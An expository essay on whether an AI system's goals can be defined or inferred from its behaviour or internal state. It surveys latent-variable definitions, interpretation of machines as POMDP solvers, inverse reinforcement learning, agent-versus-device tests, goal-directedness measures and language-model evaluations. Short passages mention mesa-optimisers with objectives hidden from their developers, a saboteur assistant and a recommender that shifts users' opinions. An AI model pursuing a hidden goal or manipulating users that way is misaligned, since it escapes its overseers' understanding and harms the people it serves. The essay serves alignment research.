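Shah never said who the variable must be hidden from. Outside alignment research, *Latent variable theory* (2008), a paper on measurement in psychology, argues that the difference between observed and latent variables is purely epistemic. A variable is observed if we can infer it from the data with certainty, and latent if the inference is prone to error. *Conceptual definitions of latent variables* quotes a definition by Bollen under which a variable is latent in a given sample if its value is missing for at least some cases. Under either definition, the same quantity can be latent for one observer and observed by another.

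If the variable has to be latent to the agent, the definition admits the door-opener, the paperclip maximiser and the fraudster. It also excludes some good assistants. Suppose an assistant asks enough well-chosen questions to learn for certain which folder the user wants deleted. Nothing about its objective is latent any more, so it no longer qualifies as a do-what-we-mean system, though it would if it had stayed uncertain.

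Perhaps the variable has to be latent to the designer instead. This fits Shah's example of iterated distillation and amplification, where nobody writes an objective down, and it excludes the apple agent, whose designer wrote down everything. But it also admits a mesa-optimiser whose objective nobody knows. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* predicts that many training procedures will produce such models. Their objectives can be entirely hidden from the people who built them, which is one of alignment researchers' main worries, but on this reading a hidden objective would qualify a model as a do-what-we-mean system.

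This reading is also hard to apply to an assistance-game robot, because it is unclear what counts as writing the objective down. The robot's designer writes a complete rule, to maximise the human's reward, and leaves one quantity for the robot to discover. The designer of the apple agent does the same. So either both objectives are latent, because each leaves a quantity to discover, or both are explicit, because each designer wrote a complete rule.

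The most attractive reading is that the variable is latent to everyone except the user. Assistance games have this structure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues specify that only the human observes θ, and later versions keep the asymmetry. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, the informed player observes "a latent state of the world", while the assistant sees only that player's actions. The robot depends on the person for information it can't get anywhere else, so this reading at least brings the person into the definition.

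It is still not enough to require that the person know the hidden variable. A thief who watches a customer's hand at a cash machine to work out her PIN would meet that requirement, because only the customer knows the number, her behaviour is the only evidence of it, and the thief's reward depends on inferring it correctly. The definition would also have to require that the variable be something the customer wants, which is the notion it was supposed to explain.

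This reading also leaves out much of what people care about, because it is hidden from them too. Dagon had made a version of this point in reply to Shah's post. *The Pointers Problem* gives an example in which an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which she prefers. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but nothing in the pictures shows it. She ranks the two worlds about equally, although she would much prefer the one without the genocide. Her preference depends on something latent in her own model of the world, so she can't be the one player who observes it.

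There is also no guarantee that a machine's model contains the same variable. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable can be translated into another's. In the exact case with two observations, each observation must be enough on its own to determine the variable, and once the variable is known, neither observation may provide any more information about the other. Two photographs of an open box would qualify if each showed how many apples were in it and they otherwise differed at random. Many sets of observations have no such variable, and in those cases a person and a machine may share no hidden quantity that "what she wants" could refer to.

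### What survives

Shah's definition describes a modeller's choice. Someone who writes θ as an unknown leaves room for evidence about it and has a reason to ask what that evidence will be. This habit is useful, and Inverse Reward Design came out of it, but the designer of the fraudster can adopt it too.

As Shah noted in his objection, how the latent variable connects to the agent's observations matters more. In an assistance game, the human's policy connects them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's change of belief depends on the entire policy, not only on the action it has just seen. If a user would press a certain button whatever her goal, the robot learns nothing about her goal when she presses it, but if she would press it under only one goal, a single press is enough for the robot to identify that goal.

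Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this connection in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid to teach it which places were valuable, and the robot then had to act alone. A number λ set how close to optimal the robot assumed its teacher to be. At λ = 0, it assumed that her movements had nothing to do with the hidden variable θ, so it learned nothing from them. At very high λ, it expected a perfect route, and since many values of θ share the same perfect route, she could not show it which one was true. The robot's loss was lowest at intermediate values of λ. θ and the robot's initial uncertainty about it were the same throughout.

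A designer can't make a machine serve its user by labelling a variable "what the user wants". Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, warns that when a model explains shoppers' choices by a hidden quantity, calling that quantity the utility function "does not make it so". He allows that a shopper may have a real utility function which the model has failed to capture. The statistician Brian Everitt went further in 1984, in a passage that *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes, claiming that a latent variable is never anything beyond what the model specifies.

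The assistant with the two folders is an example. Its designer labelled the hidden state "the folder the user wants deleted" and assumed that her answers would identify it 85% of the time. Suppose her answers instead identify the folder she opened last 85% of the time, and that this is the folder she wants deleted in only 60% of cases. The assistant still asks its two questions, acts when the answers agree, and computes an expected value of 2.975. It averages about −27.8 when scored on the folder she wants deleted, but exactly 2.975 when scored on the folder she opened last, and no other policy would do better on that second measure.

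## Can an agent's behaviour or internal state show what it is optimising?

The two-door example listed every state, reward and probability, so the only task was to find the agent's best policy. An investigator who meets an unfamiliar AI system has the reverse problem. She can watch what it does, and perhaps read its memory, and must infer what it is optimising. She may not be able to identify the system's POMDP, and even the right POMDP wouldn't tell her whom the system serves, because the assistant and the fraudster share one.

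Biehl and Virgo ask when we can treat a physical system as solving a POMDP. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a thing as a rational agent if doing so improves our predictions of it. Biehl and Virgo replace prediction with consistency, checking whether we can give the system's internal states meanings under which it reasons correctly and acts optimally. They assume that we know exactly how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption.

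### From machine states to beliefs

Biehl and Virgo model a system as a stochastic Moore machine, which has sets of internal states, inputs and outputs. An update rule μ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the input, and a function ω gives the output for each state. They consider this model general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

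A device with six memory states can carry out the optimal plan for the two doors. The first four columns of the table describe the device, and the last column is an interpretation of it.

| Machine state | Output | Next state after a left signal | Next state after a right signal | Belief that the left door is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | listen | L | R | 0.5 |
| L | listen | LL | Split | 0.85 |
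| R | listen | Split | RR | 0.15 |
| LL | open left | – | – | 0.970 |
| RR | open right | – | – | 0.030 |
| Split | leave | – | – | 0.5 |

The interpretation map ψ assigns a belief to each machine state. It must meet two conditions, the first of which is consistency. If input i takes the machine from state m to state m′, Bayes' rule must turn the belief assigned to m into the belief assigned to m′, with the machine's output as the action and i as the observation. In the table, a right signal takes the device from L to Split, and Bayes' rule takes the belief from 0.85 back to 0.5, the belief assigned to Split.

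The other condition is optimality. The machine's output in each state must be the action that the POMDP's optimal policy π\* prescribes for the belief assigned to that state:

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

The table does not quite meet this condition, because Start and Split carry the same belief but the device listens in one and leaves in the other. The interpreter can fix this by including in the hidden state how many more times the agent may listen.

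Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine built from a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. Its internal state m is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 when m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and it updates m by a formula. After output 1 and input 1, m becomes (5 − 3m)/(20 + 6m). These rules are only arithmetic until someone interprets m as the probability that a two-valued hidden state equals 1. Suppose m is 0.1. In Sondik's POMDP, output 1 then leaves a 0.47 chance that the next hidden state is 1. Input 1 has probability 0.2 in that state and 0.6 in the other, so Bayes' rule gives an updated probability of 0.094/0.412, or about 0.228. The formula gives the same number, which is above 0.1188, so the machine switches to output 2.

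The values for output 1 are 4 in the first hidden state and −4 in the second. For output 2 they are 0 and −3. The machine is optimal only if these numbers are costs, as in Sondik's paper, though Biehl and Virgo label them as rewards in their table. For example, when m is 1, the machine chooses output 2, with a value of 0, over output 1, with a value of 4. The mislabelling is harmless, because minimising costs is the same as maximising the same numbers with their signs reversed.

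The hidden state and the payoffs need not exist in the physical world because, as Biehl and Virgo stress, both belong to the interpretation. The machine never receives the rewards, and whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine. If the six-state device were connected to a random signal generator, with no doors or tiger present, it would still admit an interpretation on which it is trying to avoid a tiger.

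### An objective for every deterministic machine

Every deterministic machine can meet these conditions. The following construction is not in Biehl and Virgo's paper, but their definitions allow it. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state, and let ψ(m) assign probability 1 to m. In the model, inputs arrive with fixed positive probabilities, and the hidden state updates on them exactly as the machine's state does, whatever the machine outputs. The reward is 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other output.

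The interpretation is consistent. It initially assigns probability 1 to the hidden state being m, and after input i it assigns probability 1 to the hidden state being m′, as Bayes' rule requires. It is also optimal. Outputs do not affect later hidden states, so only the immediate reward matters, and ω(m) is the only output that earns it.

A traffic light therefore counts as an agent. On this interpretation, its belief about which phase it is in is certain, and its only objective is to show red in the red phase and green in the green phase. The device at the two doors also gets a new objective, which is to listen twice and then take whichever action it actually takes next.

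The construction fails for machines with random updates. If one input can lead to either of two states, Biehl and Virgo's condition requires both states to carry the same belief, because the evidence was the same, but copying gives them different beliefs. Some random machines have no interpretation. One example is a machine that ignores its inputs, tosses an internal coin at every step, and outputs "heads" or "tails". Its two possible next states must carry the same belief, and an optimal policy assigns only one output to each belief, yet the two states give different outputs. The definition therefore rejects the coin-tosser but accepts the traffic light, though neither seems to have a goal.

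The two conditions do not provide a rule for telling honest interpretations from those whose reward function merely restates what the machine does. Someone could reasonably reject the copied interpretation for that reason, but they would need such a rule to do so.

### Unlimited observation of behaviour

Perhaps the trouble comes from having too much freedom to assign meanings to internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers only outward behaviour. Its imagined observer, "the theorist", knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials.

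They describe such behaviour as a transducer, an object that produces an output at random from some distribution and then, given an input, turns into another transducer. The environment is also a transducer, which takes the system's actions as input and returns sensor readings, along with a signal that marks success or its absence. The system never sees this signal. A system is optimal for an environment if no other behaviour is more likely to succeed at least once, and the theorist may then attribute to the system the beliefs and goal that the environment represents.

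Every system is optimal for some environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains the proofs and defines a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every behaviour has zero probability of success there, so all behaviours are optimal.

That interpretation is empty, so we might ask for an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic system and for no others. Random behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal because it amounts to choosing at random among several other behaviours. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them must be at least as likely to succeed.

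For a deterministic system, they build a test in which the environment gives the system a 3/4 chance of success at each step, provided it has so far behaved exactly as specified. After any deviation, the environment turns into doom. The specified behaviour is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while a system that deviates on its first move with probability p fails with probability at least p/4. As in the copied interpretation, the system's goal is to act exactly as it does.

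McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because determinism is the only recognisable feature that separates the behaviour of agents from other behaviour. The result depends on which behaviours are being compared. In a simplified version of a puzzle about an absent-minded driver, he must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off or never does, he fails. If he turns off with probability q at each exit, he succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2. Among drivers without memory, random behaviour is therefore uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this lack of memory will help explain why some attributions are better than others, but their framework does not yet rank them.

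Beliefs are no easier to infer from behaviour than goals. In another of their examples, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step but does not find out whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, but if it failed, only action B would bring a first. Successes after the first count for nothing, so the action matters only if the first step failed, and the optimal system always chooses B. An observer who took this choice as a sign of what the system thought likely would wrongly conclude that it believed it had failed, when the probability of failure is only 10%.

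Shah had reached a similar conclusion from decision theory in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a forum post from December 2018. Coherence arguments hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each trade and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. An agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people had inferred from this that a sufficiently advanced AI would pursue goals in the world, which could make it dangerous.

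Shah pointed out that a utility function can score entire histories of the universe. For any agent, one such function assigns 1 to histories in which the agent acts as it actually would at every step, and 0 to the rest. The agent's behaviour maximises this function, even if the agent is a robot that only twitches. Shah argued that we need some further argument to predict that advanced AI will have goals, not that it will lack them. The coherence arguments do constrain an agent if its utility depends only on something simple, such as the money it holds, but that is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about.

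### Inferring a reward when the world is known

All these constructions let the interpreter invent the environment or score the agent's own actions. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves less freedom, because the investigator usually knows how the environment works and has to infer only the reward function. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Suppose an agent observes the full state, and label its chosen action in every state as action 1. Its policy is optimal for a list R of state rewards exactly when, for every other action a,

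(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state. The inequality means that action 1 leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

A constant reward always passes. If every state gives a reward of c, every state has a long-run value of c/(1 − γ), and the left-hand side is zero for every action. Every policy is then optimal, because all policies yield the same reward. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb to choose among the solutions, such as preferring rewards under which the observed actions do much better than the alternatives.

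Excluding constant rewards still leaves many candidates. Suppose an investigator knows that the agent plans perfectly and knows everything about the two-door problem except the penalty for meeting the tiger. She sees the agent follow the listen-twice plan, which is optimal for every penalty between about 18 and 232, so she can't tell whether the penalty is 20 or 200, however long she watches. With a penalty below this range, the agent would open a door after one signal, and with a penalty above it, the agent would leave at once.

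She could identify the penalty by changing the problem so that she tells the agent the exact probability that a door is safe and lets it open the door or leave. An agent with a penalty of 100 will start opening the door once the probability passes 0.909, and a different penalty would change that threshold. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) cites a more general result by Amin and Singh (2016) that the reward function can be fully determined only from the agent's optimal policies in several environments.

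The investigator could infer the penalty from the switching point only because she knew that the agent planned perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and can make mistakes. Many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour, as the two-door agent illustrates.

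| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| finds the policy with the highest expected reward | the original payoffs |
| produces the listen-twice plan whatever the reward | zero for everything |
| takes whichever action pays most immediately | 1 for each action in the listen-twice plan |
| finds the policy with the lowest expected reward | the original payoffs with their signs reversed |

In the last row, the agent wants to meet the tiger and is as bad as possible at achieving this, which is the same sign reversal as in Sondik's example. All four pairs predict the same action in every situation, so watching the agent in this problem for longer cannot separate them. But they imply different ways to help the agent. The reversal matters a great deal here because an assistant that inferred the last pair would lead the agent to the tiger.

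Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair does not rule out the degenerate ones, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the second and third rows consist of the behaviour plus a few fixed lines of code, so they are within a constant of the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds only a few lines.

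Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the planner-reward pair people would accept as correct is likely to be more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes. That information is not in the behaviour. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people's errors look like or which reactions show that something went badly. Inverse Reward Design depends on one such assumption, that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. The method can infer a reward because it fixes the planner in advance.

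Looking inside the device can help in favourable cases. If the two-door device stored a list of payoffs and searched for the plan with the highest total, the investigator could change an entry and see whether the behaviour changed to match. If it did, she would have good reason to call that list the objective. But she would be relying on a rule that stored numbers count as an objective when they guide a search, and neither Biehl and Virgo's conditions nor a preference for short programs includes that rule. A device that followed the six-state table directly would have no such list.

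### What competence does reveal

Behaviour can still be informative when the investigator chooses the goals. Richens and colleagues study agents that take goals as instructions, and ask what an agent must have learned to do well at many goals. Their environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

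They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct how the environment works. Suppose an investigator doesn't know that a latch opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have the latch open at most k times in 50 pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than k times. The robot's first move shows which outcome is more likely. If she raises k one at a time, a perfect robot will switch from right to left at k = 35, and dividing 35 by 50 gives 0.7.

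Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the error bound neatly. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty pushes correspond to a goal of depth 101. At that depth, the error in the latch's estimated probability is at most about 0.065 if the robot is perfect and 0.092 if δ is 0.5. At depth 10,001, the bound for a perfect robot falls to 0.0065. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it does reasonably well on long enough goals compared with the best possible agent.

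Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also say their main theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

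This result avoids the trivial interpretations because the investigator picks the goals and success is measured in the real environment, so nobody can make an incompetent agent look competent by inventing a world in which it does well. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning works out the policy from the goal and environment, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy and environment, and their method works out the environment from the policy and goal. Because the investigator has to supply the goal, the method can show what an agent knows, but not what it would pursue if nobody gave it an instruction.

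They left open what an agent must learn if it sees only part of its environment, the case that matters for latent variables. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that act at random, although the estimate for random agents is less accurate and requires δ to be below 1/2. This limit makes sense for the either-or goals, because an agent that picks a side by tossing a coin wins half the time whatever the latch does, and so meets the standard for δ = 1/2 without knowing anything.

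Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider a hidden fact that stays fixed while the agent works, such as which of two maps is correct. Suppose that near-optimal behaviour passes through the same observed state in both cases, but that the best actions there have nothing in common. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must carry different memories into that state. The difference between the two distributions of memory, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

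1 − ε/(ργᵗΔ) − ε/(ργᵘΔ)

Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible value, ρ is a lower bound on the probability that it reaches the shared state, and Δ is how much worse the wrong actions are there. The agent takes t steps to reach that state in one case and u steps in the other, and γ is the discount factor per step. If ργᵗ and ργᵘ are both 0.8, Δ is 10 and ε is 1, the difference is at least 0.75. An observer who could read the memory could then identify the correct map at least 87.5% of the time, if the two maps were equally likely beforehand.

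The proof does not assume that the agent uses Bayes' rule or has an explicit variable for the hidden fact. Its standard is high, because Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with one that acts optimally for the true case from the start. The two-door agent scores 7.025 less than that optimal agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though its memory clearly tracks the safe door.

An investigator could use this result to look for the information a system must keep track of. If the hidden fact is which of two folders a user wants deleted, an assistant that is nearly optimal at satisfying her and a saboteur that is nearly optimal at destroying the folder she needs must both have memories that distinguish the two cases.

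## Can goals be told from mere behaviour by how well they predict it?

Describing a traffic light as wanting to show red in the red phase tells us nothing if we already know about the timer. The main reply to such trivial interpretations is that a goal should count only if it explains a system's behaviour better than a rival account does. The idea is Dennett's, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates it with examples he used. Newton's laws explain a stone's fall better than a desire to reach the ground, which leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the goal is clearly the better explanation, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while the network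 that picks its moves is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a comparison between two classes of hypothesis. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. An agent hypothesis specifies a utility function, and the observer works out which actions would serve it. If both classes start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

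P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over every agent in the agent class, and M_d is the same average for the devices.

They tested the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The agent class had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for agents that sometimes make mistakes. The devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was directly ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules, plus noisy versions of those rules.

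Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an open corridor towards the red balloon, and that moving right is the only best move for reaching red and always wrong for reaching the other balloons. A device could have any habit in that situation, and the average probability of the ten moves across all those habits is 6 × 10!/13!, or 1/286. For an agent, only the target balloon and the triangle's reliability are unknown, so the average probability is 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent.

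The table gives some of Orseau and colleagues' results as the negative natural logarithm of each average probability. Lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
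| heads for one balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| same path, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon favours an agent even more strongly, because that balloon is hard to reach and a device that sees only the next square would be unlikely to get there. Neither class explains the random moves well, but the device class is favoured, with a probability of 0.92.

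The last two rows give opposite answers for the same path, depending on whether the observer included agents that change their minds. The triangle was also classified as a device when it followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid them, but no agent in their class had that goal, so they compared a rule that fitted the path with four goals that didn't.

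A larger class of devices doesn't remove the problem. Orseau and colleagues also consider including every computable device and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. But a program can contain a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device whose program is longer by a fixed amount, and no amount of behaviour can favour agents by more than that amount. They could also penalise devices for computing time, but this comparison doesn't penalise agents for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. They suggest penalising agents too, for example by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description. An observer who chose a different penalty would get a different probability that a system is an agent.

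McGregor and colleagues object that this approach assumes agents and non-agents form well-defined classes. Based on their results on optimal behaviour, they doubt that anyone can separate the two this way, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues could accept much of this, since they agree that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a non-agent, and claim only to measure how much sense each description makes to a given observer. The objection is much more serious for anyone who wants to use the probability to decide whether a machine really is an agent.

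In principle, the general version of the method can handle hidden states by letting the agent learn about its environment from observations, but the observer has to supply the model the agent starts with. The experiments avoided this by assuming that the agent knew the grid and its own position.

### Scoring one goal at a time

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the class of devices with a single alternative, an agent that acts completely at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing the utility function U.

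Since a system can pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of expected utility that it could attain. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. The score comes from whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

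π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the policies π′ that are as random as possible. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, n_D is the number of options, and E_π averages over what the system actually does.

Take a mouse that can smell whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 90% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, each candidate policy chooses an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. The best prediction has β = ln 3, which makes the mouse nine times as likely to approach the cheese as to avoid it. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

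0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.531, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. They mention that the score could be given a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity.

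If we don't know the goal, we compute the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. For the mouse, there are effectively only three to try: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. Larger classes require a search, which MacDermott and colleagues run with a small neural network. The search may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

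They tried both versions on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When the agent was rewarded for reaching one square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 on the true reward function. When any of four squares would do, it scored only 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The search over unknown goals gave 34.3 for the one-square task and 35.4 for the four-square task. In the four-square task, the agent always went to the nearest of the rewarded squares, so a goal that valued only the squares it went to predicted its behaviour better than the reward function it was optimal for. A goal that predicts behaviour well may therefore not be the one the agent was given.

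The answer also depends on which variables the goal may include. If it may include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy, even a traffic light's, gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, and they warn that scoring a language model on its output text would not be very insightful. The score can be misleadingly low if the investigator leaves out something the system cares about. They also prove that when intermediate variables carry all of the system's influence on a later outcome, the system must look at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An agent that wants a certain result next week will therefore also appear to want whatever has to be true tomorrow to bring it about.

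The definition covers POMDPs, and the variables in U may be hidden from the agent. The investigator, however, must measure them and be able to run different policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms are for problems in which the agent sees the full state.

### Changing what the actions do

Both methods score what a system does in the world as it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rock can block a pipe perfectly because it happens to be the right size, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

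Their mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%.

Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph with one node for the mouse's choice, one for its position and one for whether it gets the cheese. For each node they add a "mechanism" node, which stands for the rule that sets the original node's value. The three mechanisms are, in order, the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too.

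If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the mouse starts going left. This could still be a coincidence, so she repeats the test after arranging that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. Now its policy no longer depends on where the cheese is, which shows that it was adapting because of the effect its choice would have. To find out whether the mouse also cares about its position for its own sake, she cuts the link between position and cheese, then changes the ice. The mouse doesn't respond, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The algorithm labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't always distinguish means from ends.

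To run the test, the experimenter must be able to measure and set every variable and mechanism, including any that are hidden from the agent, and must make sure that the agent can learn about each change. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many trials. The proof that the algorithm finds the right graph also assumes that agents always respond optimally and never switch between equally good policies without a reason.

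The result also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, because its behaviour stops adapting once training ends. An investigator who tested only the finished system could therefore miss a goal it had acquired in training.

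Earlier work proposed making a content recommender safer by rewarding it for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. Because the recommender would be adapting to how its content influences people, Kenton and colleagues interpret it as influencing them in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram didn't show.

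The assistance game is a harder case. Because the human and the robot respond to the same utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues treat as an error to fix in later work. Merging two agents this way does not show that they are aligned, because the algorithm checks only whether a policy responds to a variable. It would merge a person with a machine that served her perfectly, but also with an enemy who wanted her utility to be as low as possible, if the graph had no separate node for the enemy's own utility.

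### Relative to what?

The choice of variables also determines what counts as a goal. If the experimenter leaves the true utility out of the graph, the algorithm mislabels the utility's direct causes as the utility. MacDermott and colleagues add that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the algorithm finds an agent in one drawing of the mouse example but not in another, although both represent essentially the same causal model.

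Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measure of agency depends on this kind of choice. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Each condition requires a decision from the observer. The boundary of a person holding a stick might be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues found. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless we add a principle that rules out such goals. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. Abel and colleagues call a full set of such decisions a reference frame.

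Their argument is philosophical, and they say that a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof are still to come. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames predict much better than others and they suggest predictive power as one way to choose. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another. There is no such rule for agency, so two investigators who disagree about whether a machine has a goal may have no further measurement to settle it.

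### Testing language models

The block-stacking tests in Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid part of this difficulty, because the investigators state the goal in the prompt. Shah is one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't make the effort:

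GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model's measuring skills would allow 17 cm. If it builds towers of 16.4 cm, it scores (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

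To estimate how well the model could do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model could measure any number of times. The researchers first asked it for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of the same size but always built the best tower it could, given its estimates. In other tasks, the model had to sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build these towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and 20% of the status updates came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

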